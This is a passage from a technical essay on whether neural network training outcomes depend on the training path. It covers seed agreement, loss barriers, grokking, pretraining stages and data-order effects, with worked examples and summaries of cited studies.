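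They call a training recipe a pipeline. A pipeline instance is that recipe with the seed and all other incidental details fixed, so it always produces the same policy. In each game, they trained eleven agents with each of eight reinforcement-learning algorithms, using a different instance for each agent. One of the eleven played the game to supply thirty situations, and the other ten then chose an action in each situation, both in its original form and after each intervention.

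The measure of agreement, $R$, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how much a set of probability distributions differ. When each of $N$ agents picks one action and $q_a$ is the share of agents that pick action $a$, the calculation is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 N}, \qquad \mathrm{JSD} = -\sum_a q_a \log_2 q_a$$

If all ten agents move left, the JSD is 0 and $R$ is 1. If five move left and five move right, the JSD is 1 bit and $R$ is $1 - 1/3.32$, or 0.70. $R$ would be 0 only if all ten picked different actions, which can't happen in Space Invaders because it has only six actions. If the ten agents picked among those six at random, $R$ would average about 0.35. In Breakout, which has four actions, it would average 0.47, so the same value of $R$ means less agreement there.

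The table gives average results for Space Invaders.

| Agents | Frames of training | Game scores | $R$, original situations | $R$, after interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 10 million | high | 0.511 | 0.636 |
| DQN | 10 million | high | 0.465 | 0.358 |
| VQN | 10 million | low | 0.811 | 0.937 |
| PPO | 10 million | low | 0.422 | 0.324 |
| DQN | 50,000 | low | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Random choice | none | low | 0.35 | 0.35 |

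DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the best, produced some of the best players. Yet after interventions, its ten agents agreed barely more than agents choosing at random would. We can therefore infer little from high scores about whether agents act alike. VQN's agents settled on similar actions but played badly.

PPO's low values are harder to interpret because its policies are stochastic. The procedure samples one action from each agent, repeats this thirty times and averages the results. Ten identical copies of a policy that chose actions uniformly at random would score 0.35 instead of 1, so part of the apparent disagreement may come from randomness within each policy.

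$R$ can also exaggerate differences that hardly affect play. If two agents dodge the same shot a fraction of a second apart, they count as disagreeing in the frames between the two dodges. Avery and colleagues acknowledged that agents might share a strategy while differing in individual actions, but thought this implausible and left it for later work.

Interventions did not always reduce agreement, although agreement in altered situations is usually the stricter standard. In Amidar, the $R$ of the fully trained DQN agents rose from 0.332 in the original situations to 0.582 after interventions.

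### Agreement before learning

The DQN agents agreed almost perfectly after 50,000 frames because they had learned very little, and all ten repeated the same default action whatever was on the screen. As they learned to play, they began to choose different actions, and $R$ in the original situations fell to 0.466 by 3 million frames. A researcher who measured only agreement would have concluded that this recipe was most path-robust at 50,000 frames, before the agents had learned to play.

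Language models go through a similar phase. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed during training between five of van der Wal and colleagues' pretraining seeds, at each of five model sizes. Between steps 16 and 256 the runs became much more alike, because all of them were learning how common each token is and ignoring the text before it. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart as each started to use context in a somewhat different way, although every run was getting better at prediction. They then slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

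By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they were further apart than at initialisation. An average over all tokens gives most weight to the common ones, where agreement is easiest.

To tell empty agreement from informative agreement, a researcher can check whether each policy's choices vary with the situation in a way that serves the task. The barely trained DQN agents fail this check. Ten language models that refused every request would also fail it, even though their $d$ would be zero.

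### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

If two policies choose alike on every test so far, they may still compute their choices differently and come apart on the next test. One way to look for such differences is to average the weights of two trained networks. Mix weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ in proportion $\alpha$, and compare the loss of the mixture with the same mixture of the two losses:

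$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[\, L((1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_A) - \alpha L(\theta_B) \,\big]$$

$B$ is the loss barrier. If it is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, which means that moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other barely raises the loss above that of the endpoints. In the two-valley model, the final weights $-1$ and $+1$ each have a loss of $-0.25$, and the ridge halfway between them has a loss of 0, so the barrier is 0.25.

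Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, computed such barriers for the 100 BERT models. The models fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high ones between them. One group relied on word overlap, and the other was more sensitive to grammar. Juneja and colleagues calculated the barriers from ordinary examples only, so they could find the groups without the specially designed sentences. The groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary examples.

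Similar groups appeared among models trained to recognise paraphrases. During fine-tuning, runs near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group, while runs near the centre of either group became more firmly settled in it. Longer training would probably not have brought all the runs into one group, just as it does not carry a run over the ridge in the two-valley model.

A barrier can also arise merely because two networks order their neurons differently. If we swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the network computes the same function with different weights, but averaging the weights of the two versions can produce a network that performs badly. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires either a shared early stretch of training or a rearrangement that lines up the neurons. The BERT models shared their pretraining,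 so mismatched neurons are a less likely explanation for their barriers. For separately pretrained networks, researchers have to line up the neurons first, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) does.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. To produce dissimilar models, they trained some networks on images with a small box whose position gave away the correct label, and others on images without the box. The first group relied on the box and did much worse when it was moved to a random position, while the second ignored it. Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not, even after the researchers lined up the neurons. Lubana and colleagues argue that if no straight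 low-loss path connects two networks after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, the networks use different mechanisms.

Their definition still rests on behaviour, because testing it means altering inputs and measuring the loss. Looking inside the network can reveal further differences. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that match opening and closing brackets. One seed reached accuracy comparable to that of the other runs, but its specialised attention was in a different layer. By contrast, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small language model. Whether two runs have the same mechanism depends partly on how detailed a description one uses.

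Two policies that behave almost identically now may still respond differently to further training. Yang and Park trained poorly generalising copies of their network to imitate the outputs of a good one. The outputs became more alike, but the copies generalised no better after fine-tuning. Copying the good network's internal representation did improve their generalisation, from about 0.07 to 0.28 in one case.

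### Same for what purpose, and how closely

One could object that "the same policy" would then have no meaning. Two separately trained networks almost never have identical weights, and their output probabilities, if computed precisely enough, will differ on nearly every input. If every difference counts, no useful procedure is path-robust, let alone path-independent.

But many differences don't affect anything we want to know. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 seeds of a method that adds a small trained update to a network's weights so that it predicts brain activity. Updates from different seeds pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Anyone who only needs the predictions can treat these updates as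 nearly interchangeable.

A claim of sameness therefore needs a use and a tolerance. The use determines which situations count, and how much. For choices, we can write

$$d_D(\pi, \pi') = \Pr_{s \sim D}\big[\pi(s) \ne \pi'(s)\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of situations in which the policy will work. If dangerous situations make up one in a thousand, two policies that disagree in all of them have a distance of only 0.001 from that source. A developer who cares about those situations has to test them separately or give them more weight. The use also determines which standard is relevant. For someone buying a finished image classifier, equal scores may be enough, but a developer who plans to fine-tune a checkpoint needs to know how it responds to training. Someone who wants to run a network on a small device might care that, in one regime of steady training, Manning-Coe and colleagues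 could compress networks five times as far as grokked networks with the same features.

The tolerance should reflect how large a difference would matter for that use. Seed variation limits what a comparison can detect. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ and will exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$, only one time in twenty. Ginjala and colleagues measured a $\sigma$ of 0.108 for the relative gap in error rates between ethnic groups, so two single runs must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed this threshold. The sampling error that researchers usually report is often too small to set the threshold. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, it was 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

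A difference below that limit could still matter to the people the model serves. If a gap of 0.2 would be unacceptable, researchers should train more runs rather than raise the tolerance to 0.30.

Two policies can also each be within tolerance of a third without being within tolerance of each other. If policy A differs from B on 3% of problems, and B differs from C on another 3%, A and C can differ on 6%. A developer might retrain a model ten times, changing the curriculum slightly each time, and compare each version only with the previous one. Every version could pass, and the last could still differ from the original on 30% of problems.

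## Why agreement between runs does not show that the path is irrelevant

Suppose ten runs of one recipe end in policies that count as the same, by a suitable measure and within a sensible tolerance. The developer may then reason like this:

1. The runs ended in similar policies.
2. If the path mattered, the runs would have ended in different policies.
3. So the path does not matter.

The third statement follows from the first two, and the developer has checked the first. The second is false in general. It would hold if the ten runs had taken very different paths, but runs of one recipe differ only in their chance features. If the curriculum they share determines the outcome, all ten runs will agree.

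The same mistake can make a model look incapable. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a language model with only 11,856 weights to give the last digit of $a \cdot b + c \cdot d$, where each letter stands for a digit. When the training set covered about 8% of the possible inputs, the model failed to generalise with all ten seeds. With 40% coverage, the same network learned the task almost perfectly with all five seeds, so the earlier failures did not reflect a limit on what such a small network could learn. The ten runs all failed because they shared the same low coverage. Coverage is a feature of the data and not of the path, but a shared path setting could make runs agree in the same way.

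### A common route

Runs can also have more in common than the developer intended. Even with different initial weights and differently shuffled data, they may go through the same stages in the same order. A language model might always learn how common each word is, then which words tend to follow each other, and only then how to use a whole paragraph. If the final policy depends on these stages and their order, the runs will still agree because they all followed the same sequence.

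Training runs may end with similar policies because many paths lead there, or because all the runs took the same path. Both explanations fit the agreement equally well, so telling them apart requires changing a run's usual path and checking where it ends up.

Training runs can follow a similar path without a curriculum. If some examples are easier for a network to learn than others, it will learn them first even when the data are thoroughly mixed. Ten runs on shuffled data may therefore learn things in nearly the same order.

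### Three hypotheses and ten runs

To work out how much the agreement should change the developer's mind, suppose the developer starts with three equally likely hypotheses. The first is that the procedure is path-independent. The second is that it is path-robust but path-dependent, so all runs with one curriculum agree but another curriculum would give a different policy. The third is that each run has an even chance of ending in either of two policies, whatever the curriculum.

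Under the first two hypotheses, ten runs with the same curriculum are certain to agree. Under the third, they agree with probability $(1/2)^9 = 1/512$, because the first run can end in either policy and each of the other nine has to match it.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance that ten runs agree | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-independent | 33.3% | 1 | 49.95% |
| Path-robust but path-dependent | 33.3% | 1 | 49.95% |
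| Even chance of two outcomes | 33.3% | 1/512 | 0.10% |

The agreement is worth something. It nearly eliminates the third hypothesis, and the probability of path independence rises from a third to a half. But it can't rise any further this way. After a thousand more agreeing runs, the third hypothesis would be dead and the first would still be at 50%. Bayes' rule for the ratio of the first two hypotheses explains why:

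$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}$$

$D$ is the agreement between the runs. It is certain under both hypotheses, so the last fraction is 1 and the ratio stays at one to one. A single run with another curriculum could change the ratio, because the two hypotheses predict different results for that run.

Path independence would end up with a high probability if the developer assumed at the start that path-robust but path-dependent procedures are rare. With 10% on that hypothesis and 45% on each of the other two, path independence would end at about 82%. That high figure comes from the starting assumption, which the ten runs did nothing to support. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such procedures do occur in practice, because seeds agreed closely within the web branch and within the safety branch, but the two branches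 lost very different amounts of refusal.

Agreement between seeds may still count slightly in favour of path independence. Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that the different kinds of path dependence go together. If they're right, a procedure that is sensitive to its curriculum will also tend to be sensitive to its seed. Suppose ten runs would certainly agree if the procedure were path independent, but would agree with a probability of only 80% if it were sensitive to its curriculum. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25 rather than 1, and further runs might raise it. The strength of this evidence depends on how strongly the kinds of path dependence are correlated, which nobody can learn by varying the seed of a single recipe.

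### How much order a shuffle tests

One could object that seeds do change the path, because each seed shuffles the data differently. Ten runs follow ten different orders, so if order mattered, some of the runs should stand out.

Take a training set of ten easy problems and ten hard ones, and keep track only of which kind comes when. There are

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

possible orders. Only two of them are fully blocked, with all ten problems of one kind before any of the other. A random shuffle produces one of these two about once in 92,000 attempts, so the chance that even one of ten runs gets a blocked order is about 1 in 9,200. Weaker orderings are also uncommon. Nine or more of the first ten problems are of the same kind in only 0.11% of shuffles. In 82% of shuffles, the first ten problems split five to five or six to four.

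With more data, shuffles become even more alike. If there are a thousand problems of each kind, the share of easy ones in the first half of training averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. With a million of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.035 points. In a large training set, practically every shuffle mixes the two kinds evenly from beginning to end.

Shuffled runs therefore test whether small departures from an even mixture change the final policy. If the effect of order were proportional to the imbalance, a researcher could in principle measure it across many shuffles and extrapolate to a blocked order. But the extrapolation would be very long, because a blocked order is 4.4 standard deviations from the average shuffle with ten problems of each kind, and about 1,400 with a million of each. The extrapolation would also fail if the effect had a threshold, like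 the ridge in the two-valley model.

In the mathematics example, the shuffles test even less, because they only reorder problems of equal difficulty. Changing the seed also does not change other chosen features, such as which SFT checkpoint a run starts from or whether SFT comes before reinforcement learning.

### When the runs disagree

The opposite inference also fails. If seeds disagree, it doesn't follow that the curriculum matters.

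Ootani gives an example using the number of processor threads, a setting almost nobody would expect to matter. Changing it alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how the last digits are rounded. Ootani repeated runs with the same seed but a different number of threads, and in 49 of 300 cases one run generalised and the other didn't. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. But neither change detectably shifted the overall share of runs that generalised, and the 95% confidence intervals for the shift lay within ten percentage points of zero.

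Earlier in the project, Ootani's single runs had seemed to show that the thread count determined whether the network generalised, and that graphics processors suppressed generalisation. Both effects disappeared with more seeds. The rounding had changed which runs succeeded but not the probability of success.

A curriculum could have the same kind of effect. Under the third hypothesis in the table, one easy-to-hard run and one hard-to-easy run would end in different policies half the time. A developer who compared only these two runs might attribute the difference to the curriculum. The procedure would not be path-independent, since some pairs of paths lead to different policies. But neither curriculum would make either policy more likely, so switching curricula would not help.

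### Image classifiers that learn along similar routes

Several studies report convergence between networks that differ in much more than their random seeds. The most extensive is *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), who trained 2,296 networks to classify small photographs into ten categories. The networks covered six architectures and ten seeds, and differed in optimiser, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and whether training used cropped and flipped copies of the photographs. They recorded each network at about 70 moments, which gave them 151,407 snapshots.

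They described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to the ten categories for every one of the 50,000 training images. They then compared snapshots with the Bhattacharyya distance

$$d_B(p,q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}$$

where $p_n(c)$ and $q_n(c)$ are the probabilities that the two snapshots give to category $c$ for image $n$. The distance is zero if all the probabilities match, and it grows as they overlap less.

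A three-dimensional map captured 76% of the structure of the distances between the snapshots, and a fifty-dimensional map captured 98%, although the full space had 450,000 dimensions. The networks started at nearly the same point, ended near the correct answers and took similar routes in between. Architecture affected the route most, followed by the optimiser. A large network followed much the same route as a small one of similar design, but faster.

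This study deliberately varied several features, so it is much better evidence of path independence than a comparison of seeds. But it didn't vary the curriculum, since every network received its batches in random order. The similar end points on the training images are unsurprising, because Mao and colleagues picked architectures that could fit all of those images. On new images, the median error ranged from 9.6% for large residual networks to 39.7% for fully connected ones. The most striking result is that the networks followed a common route during training, which makes their agreement at the end hard to interpret.

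Mao and colleagues also trained some networks to fit photographs with random labels, then continued training them with the correct labels. On the training images, these networks typically rejoined the usual route within three passes through the data. On test images, they came close to the ordinary networks midway through training, but then moved away and ended with a higher error. A developer who compared predictions only on the training images would have concluded that the random labels had no lasting effect.

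This experiment deliberately changed the starting checkpoint, and the change still affected one measure at the end of training. But earlier training on random labels is an extreme case, and the experiment used only one architecture, without weight decay or data augmentation. It therefore doesn't show how long the effects of a more ordinary starting checkpoint would last.

Mao and colleagues suspected that the routes resemble each other because of the structure of typical data and because of standard initialisation. Standard initialisation makes nearly every network begin by giving all categories about the same probability, so the runs start with similar behaviour even when their weights have nothing in common. To investigate, they trained networks on artificial data from ten very different starting points. The runs quickly merged when a few directions in the data accounted for most of the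 variation, but stayed more clearly apart when the variation was spread evenly.

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the narrow set of routes comes from the task, not from a lack of flexibility in the networks. It bases this on linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. If this is right, some tasks should draw runs back together even after the path is deliberately changed. The random-label networks suggest that runs drawn together in this way can behave very similarly on training images and still differ on new ones.

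### A shared order of learning

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) studied which images networks learn first. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with different initial weights and random batches. For each image, they calculated the share of copies that classified it correctly and averaged this share over training, so images that the copies learned early have a high average.

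These averages had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 copies. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older design with nearly twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others. The order on a common test set also stayed nearly the same when groups of networks trained on separate random portions of the data.

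Hacohen and colleagues varied features such as the optimiser, learning rate, initialisation method and architecture across their experiments, but the networks in these comparisons all trained on randomly ordered data. Easy images were available from the beginning, so each network could learn them first. We can't tell from this what would have happened to a network that saw only hard images for the first third of training.

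They did try changing the order once, with a curriculum based on the order that networks naturally follow. It did not seem to help, though they reported this in one sentence without figures. The result fits the view that order matters little, but it also fits the view that the networks were already following this curriculum, so imposing it changed hardly anything.

Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 networks to classify artificial images of striped patches by colour and orientation. The networks learned the patches in different orders, depending on the seed, but still reached similar performance. By the end, they had also begun to get the same test images right. A shared path can't explain this partial agreement, so the experiment is better evidence about whether different paths lead to similar results, although the differences between the paths still came from chance.

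The shared order seems to come from the combination of neural networks and natural data, not from the photographs alone. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the photographs in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the neural networks' order. When the labels were random, neural networks no longer shared an order. Ordinary training runs use both neural networks and natural data, so they will tend to reproduce the shared order however many are run.

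### Training compared with random sampling

Hubinger cited a comparison between gradient descent and drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. Random drawing has no training path, so if both methods find the same policies, the details of the path would seem to matter little.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for tasks with two categories. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of training with small batches. The researchers treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same label to every image in a test set. In each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from fresh random weights and counted how often each function appeared. They usually stopped training a network when it made no errors on the training data. Drawing random weights until a network fits would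 take far too long, so they estimated the second set of probabilities with Gaussian processes, which approximate the behaviour of very wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated across several architectures, datasets and optimisers. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A small group of functions with low error accounted for most of the probability, and training found the same group. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because most weight settings that fit the data correspond to simple functions, and that gradient descent has a smaller influence. Changing the batch size altered the probabilities, but adjusting the learning rate could compensate.

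This is good evidence that the choice of optimiser makes only a modest difference to what training finds from a random start. It is weaker evidence about other changes of path, because the probability for each function is an average over starting weights:

$$P_{\mathrm{train}}(f) = \Pr_{\theta_0}\big[\text{training from } \theta_0 \text{ ends at } f\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the random initial weights. Mingard and colleagues describe this as a measure of the size of a function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Two methods can agree on the size of every basin even when the starting point determines which basin a run ends in. If we start the two-valley model at a random point, training ends in each valley half the time, and random sampling near the bottoms of the valleys would also find each one half the time. The two methods match perfectly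 even though the order of the warm-up lessons still determines the outcome.

For path independence, the concentration of the probabilities matters more. If one function had 99.9% of the total probability, nearly every random start would lead to it. The strong bias that Mingard and colleagues found suggests this kind of concentration. But they always trained networks from fresh weights, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a checkpoint from earlier training may start in a region that random initialisation would almost never reach.

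### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parts of small tables of results from arithmetic and similar operations. Long after memorising their training examples, some of the networks went from chance to perfect performance on the remaining entries, a change known as grokking. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger counted grokking as evidence of low path dependence because he thought it "just overdetermined what we converge to".

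Grokking shows that an early state can disappear, because a network that has memorised its training examples can still learn to generalise. But if every run memorises first and generalises later, they all share the memorising stage, so we can't learn from them what would happen without it.

Manning-Coe and colleagues removed that stage by changing the scale of the initial weights, while keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Large initial weights led to grokking, and small ones led to steady learning, in which performance on new examples improves along with performance on the training set. In one task, networks had to tell ordered grids of up and down arrows from disordered ones. Both kinds of network came to rely on the grid's energy, a physical quantity that depends on how many neighbouring arrows point in opposite directions. In the other task, addition that wraps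 round like the hours on a clock, both kinds broke the problem down into waves of particular frequencies.

This is some of the better evidence for path independence, because the researchers deliberately changed the training path and found the same features at the end. But the path may have made little difference on the grids partly because the training data had ruled out the main alternative feature, magnetisation, which measures how many arrows point the same way. Earlier studies had found that networks learned a mixture of energy and magnetisation. Manning-Coe and colleagues wanted one dominant feature, so they added training grids that magnetisation would misclassify.

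More recent work makes it look less inevitable that runs will reach the same result. Ootani trained networks with AdamW, a common optimiser, and varied the weight decay. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. Ootani also cites research in which some networks trained on an arithmetic task learned one algorithm and others learned another, though both algorithms solve the task. So runs that all end with correct answers may have learned different methods. All of Ootani's runs began from the same pretrained checkpoint, and the seeds changed only which training examples were used and the order of the batches. The results show how fragile grokking can be under these chance changes, but they don't show whether another starting checkpoint would lead to a different solution.

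### Stages in language-model pretraining

Language models are a good example of larger systems whose training runs follow a common route. Van der Wal and colleagues did 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences. Everything else was the same for runs of the same size, including the source text, batch size and learning-rate schedule.

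They summarised the weights of each checkpoint with statistics and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. At the smallest model size, the runs moved from one state to the next around steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, with standard deviations between 700 and 3,500 steps. Of the 50 runs, all but two outliers went through the states in a straight sequence.

Some abilities also appeared at a similar time across runs. The models began to answer better than chance around step 1,000, close to the point at which Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads form in language models. An induction head is a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will come next again. Van der Wal and colleagues cite another study that found that this and several other mechanisms emerge at similar points in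 training across models of the same family, regardless of size.

The runs shared a learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of their common timing. The internal representations changed fastest near step 2,000, when the warm-up ended, and then changed more slowly as the learning rate fell. With a longer warm-up, a run might go through the same stages later, or go through slightly different ones. Comparing seeds under one schedule can't tell us which would happen, so the agreement between these runs doesn't establish that language models develop in this order however they are trained.

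The final models also differed in many of their answers, even though the runs had passed through the same stages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is around 25%, this would mean that two runs gave the same answer about 62% of the time.

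The two outliers, both with 410 million parameters, are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a run leaves the common route. They entered the third of the five states early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later had sudden rises in loss. Their weights began to follow an unusual course long before their scores fell, and they ended with clearly worse scores than the other eight. This fits the idea that the route matters, but the evidence is weak because nobody deliberately diverted these runs, and some underlying instability could have caused both the unusual course and the poor scores.

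Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that future work use these runs to study whether the changes of state are connected with the formation of mechanisms such as induction heads. They warn that the early changes may be too consistent for researchers to learn much from the runs. If a change of state and the formation of a mechanism happen at about the same step with every seed, the runs can't show whether one depends on the other, and researchers may have to intervene in training to find out.

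## How the order of training data shapes the outcome

One way to intervene on a training path is to change the order of the examples while keeping the data and the objective the same. If changing the order makes the final policies differ more than changing the seed does, the training procedure is path-dependent in the strict sense.

### Why gradient steps do not commute

Suppose training takes one step on batch A and one on batch B, starting from weights $\theta$. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the two losses at $\theta$, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ for their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. This changes the gradient for B to approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$, so after both steps the weights are

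$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

Taking B first gives the same expression with A and B swapped, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

To check this, take a model with one weight at $x = 0$, a learning rate of 0.1, and the losses

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{3}{2}(x+1)^2$$

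The gradients at 0 are −1 for A and 3 for B, and the second derivatives are 1 and 3, so the formula gives a difference of 0.01 × (−3 − 3) = −0.06. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.1, where the gradient for B is 3.3, and then to −0.23. If B comes first, the weight moves to −0.3, where the gradient for A is −1.3, and then to −0.17. The difference between the final weights is −0.06, which matches the formula exactly because quadratic losses have no higher-order terms.

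The difference shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so a rate ten times smaller makes it a hundred times smaller. It also depends on how the two batches' losses differ. If both losses had their minimum at $x = 1$, the gradients at 0 would be −1 and −3, the two terms would cancel, and the order would make no difference. With many weights, a shared minimum isn't enough, because the two Hessians also have to commute.

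### When the differences cancel and when they last

When the same model alternates between A and B for a long time, each pair of steps multiplies any earlier difference in $x$ by 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so less than 1% of that difference remains after ten pairs. But the effect of the last pair remains, because no later steps shrink it. A run that ends on B settles at −0.62 and a run that ends on A settles at −0.46, however long training lasts. The best value for both losses together is −0.5.

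With a learning rate of 0.01, the two runs end at −0.511 and −0.496. If the rate decays slowly to zero, both converge to −0.5. Decay works like averaging because, with smaller steps, the weight depends on the combined effect of A and B rather than on which batch came last.

Shuffling also reduces order effects by making their directions more random from step to step. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, points out that the sum of the order-dependent terms grows in proportion to the number of steps if they point in a consistent direction, but only with the square root of that number if they point in random directions. Over 10,000 steps, a consistent effect would add up to 100 times as much as a random one of the same size per step.

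Once an order effect has carried the weights into another valley, shuffling the data or decaying the learning rate may not undo it. In the two-valley model, decaying the learning rate after the warm-up would only make a run settle more precisely in the valley it had already entered.

In an extreme example from LeDoux, a small transformer was trained on addition modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Four ways of ordering the data were compared, all using the same pairs once per epoch (a full pass through the data). With a fresh shuffle in every epoch, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. A fixed order that sorted the pairs in strides of 99 reached 99.5% at epoch 487, and a single random shuffle, repeated in every epoch, reached it at epoch 659. The fourth order, which sorted the pairs by their answers, prevented learning altogether.

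The successful network represented numbers with waves, and the order of the data determined their basic frequency. For the strided order this frequency was 101, which is roughly 9,973 divided by 99. LeDoux found the same basic frequency with every seed tested.

Such a large effect probably occurs only when training data is scarce. In a one-seed comparison on a smaller version of the task, with 26.5% of all pairs available for training, the fresh shuffle also succeeded, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster.

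### Ten orders of one corpus

The one-weight example suggests that order should matter most when batches disagree and the learning rate stays high until the end. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested both conditions in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The training data were competition mathematics problems, split into two halves with no problems in common. Half A gave the correct whole-number answers, and half B gave answers that were one too high. Nothing in a new problem showed which convention applied.

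Each model then answered 200 new problems four times each. Chen marked every answer under both conventions and calculated

$$C = \mathrm{acc}_A + \mathrm{acc}_B, \qquad S = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_B}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the total accuracy when either convention counts as correct, and $S$ is the share of those correct answers that follow convention B.

Chen compared ten orders of the data, from mixing both halves in every batch to finishing A before starting B. The orders between these extremes alternated blocks of A with blocks of B. Chen trained on each order for the same number of steps with three seeds, once with a learning rate that decayed to zero and once with a constant rate. The table gives $S$ for eight of the orders. It omits blocks of three and six steps, which gave results close to those for blocks of nine.

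| Order of the data | $S$, decaying rate | $S$, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B mixed in every batch | 0.413 | 0.363 |
| Alternating every step | 0.449 | 0.425 |
| Alternating every 9 steps | 0.414 | 0.450 |
| Alternating every 18 steps | 0.426 | 0.482 |
| Alternating every 27 steps | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Batches of only A or only B, in random order | 0.425 | 0.585 |
| Alternating every 54 steps | 0.492 | 0.816 |
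| All of A, then all of B | 0.869 | 0.850 |

Without the last two rows, the orders differed by at most 0.042 with a decaying learning rate and 0.222 with a constant one. With three seeds per order, Chen could reliably detect only differences of about 0.07 or more. Order may therefore still have had an effect in the decayed runs that was too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

Chen also derived a bound on how far the order can move the final weights:

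$$\|\theta(T) - \bar\theta(T)\| \;\le\; 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\cdot \tau \cdot \max_t \|w(t)\|$$

Here $\theta(T)$ denotes the final weights, $\bar\theta(T)$ the weights that perfectly mixed training would have reached, and $\alpha$ the proportion of A in the data. The order of the data enters through $\tau$, the length of one full cycle of A and B. The schedule enters through $w(t)$, which measures how much an update at time $t$ still affects the final weights. It combines the learning rate at $t$, the difference between the two gradients, and how much of the update's effect survives later training.

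With a constant learning rate, the last steps are large and no later training shrinks their effect, as in the run that settles at −0.62. A decaying rate puts the large steps early, so later training can shrink their effect. The bound is a first-order approximation, and Chen uses it to predict the direction of effects but not their size.

If all of A comes before all of B, one cycle lasts the whole run and the bound rules out very little. Training in this order gave almost the same result under both schedules. Training on B first and A second, with decay, lowered $S$ from 0.869 to 0.034 but changed total accuracy by only 0.002. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.02 to 0.03, so by this measure the procedure was path-robust but path-dependent.

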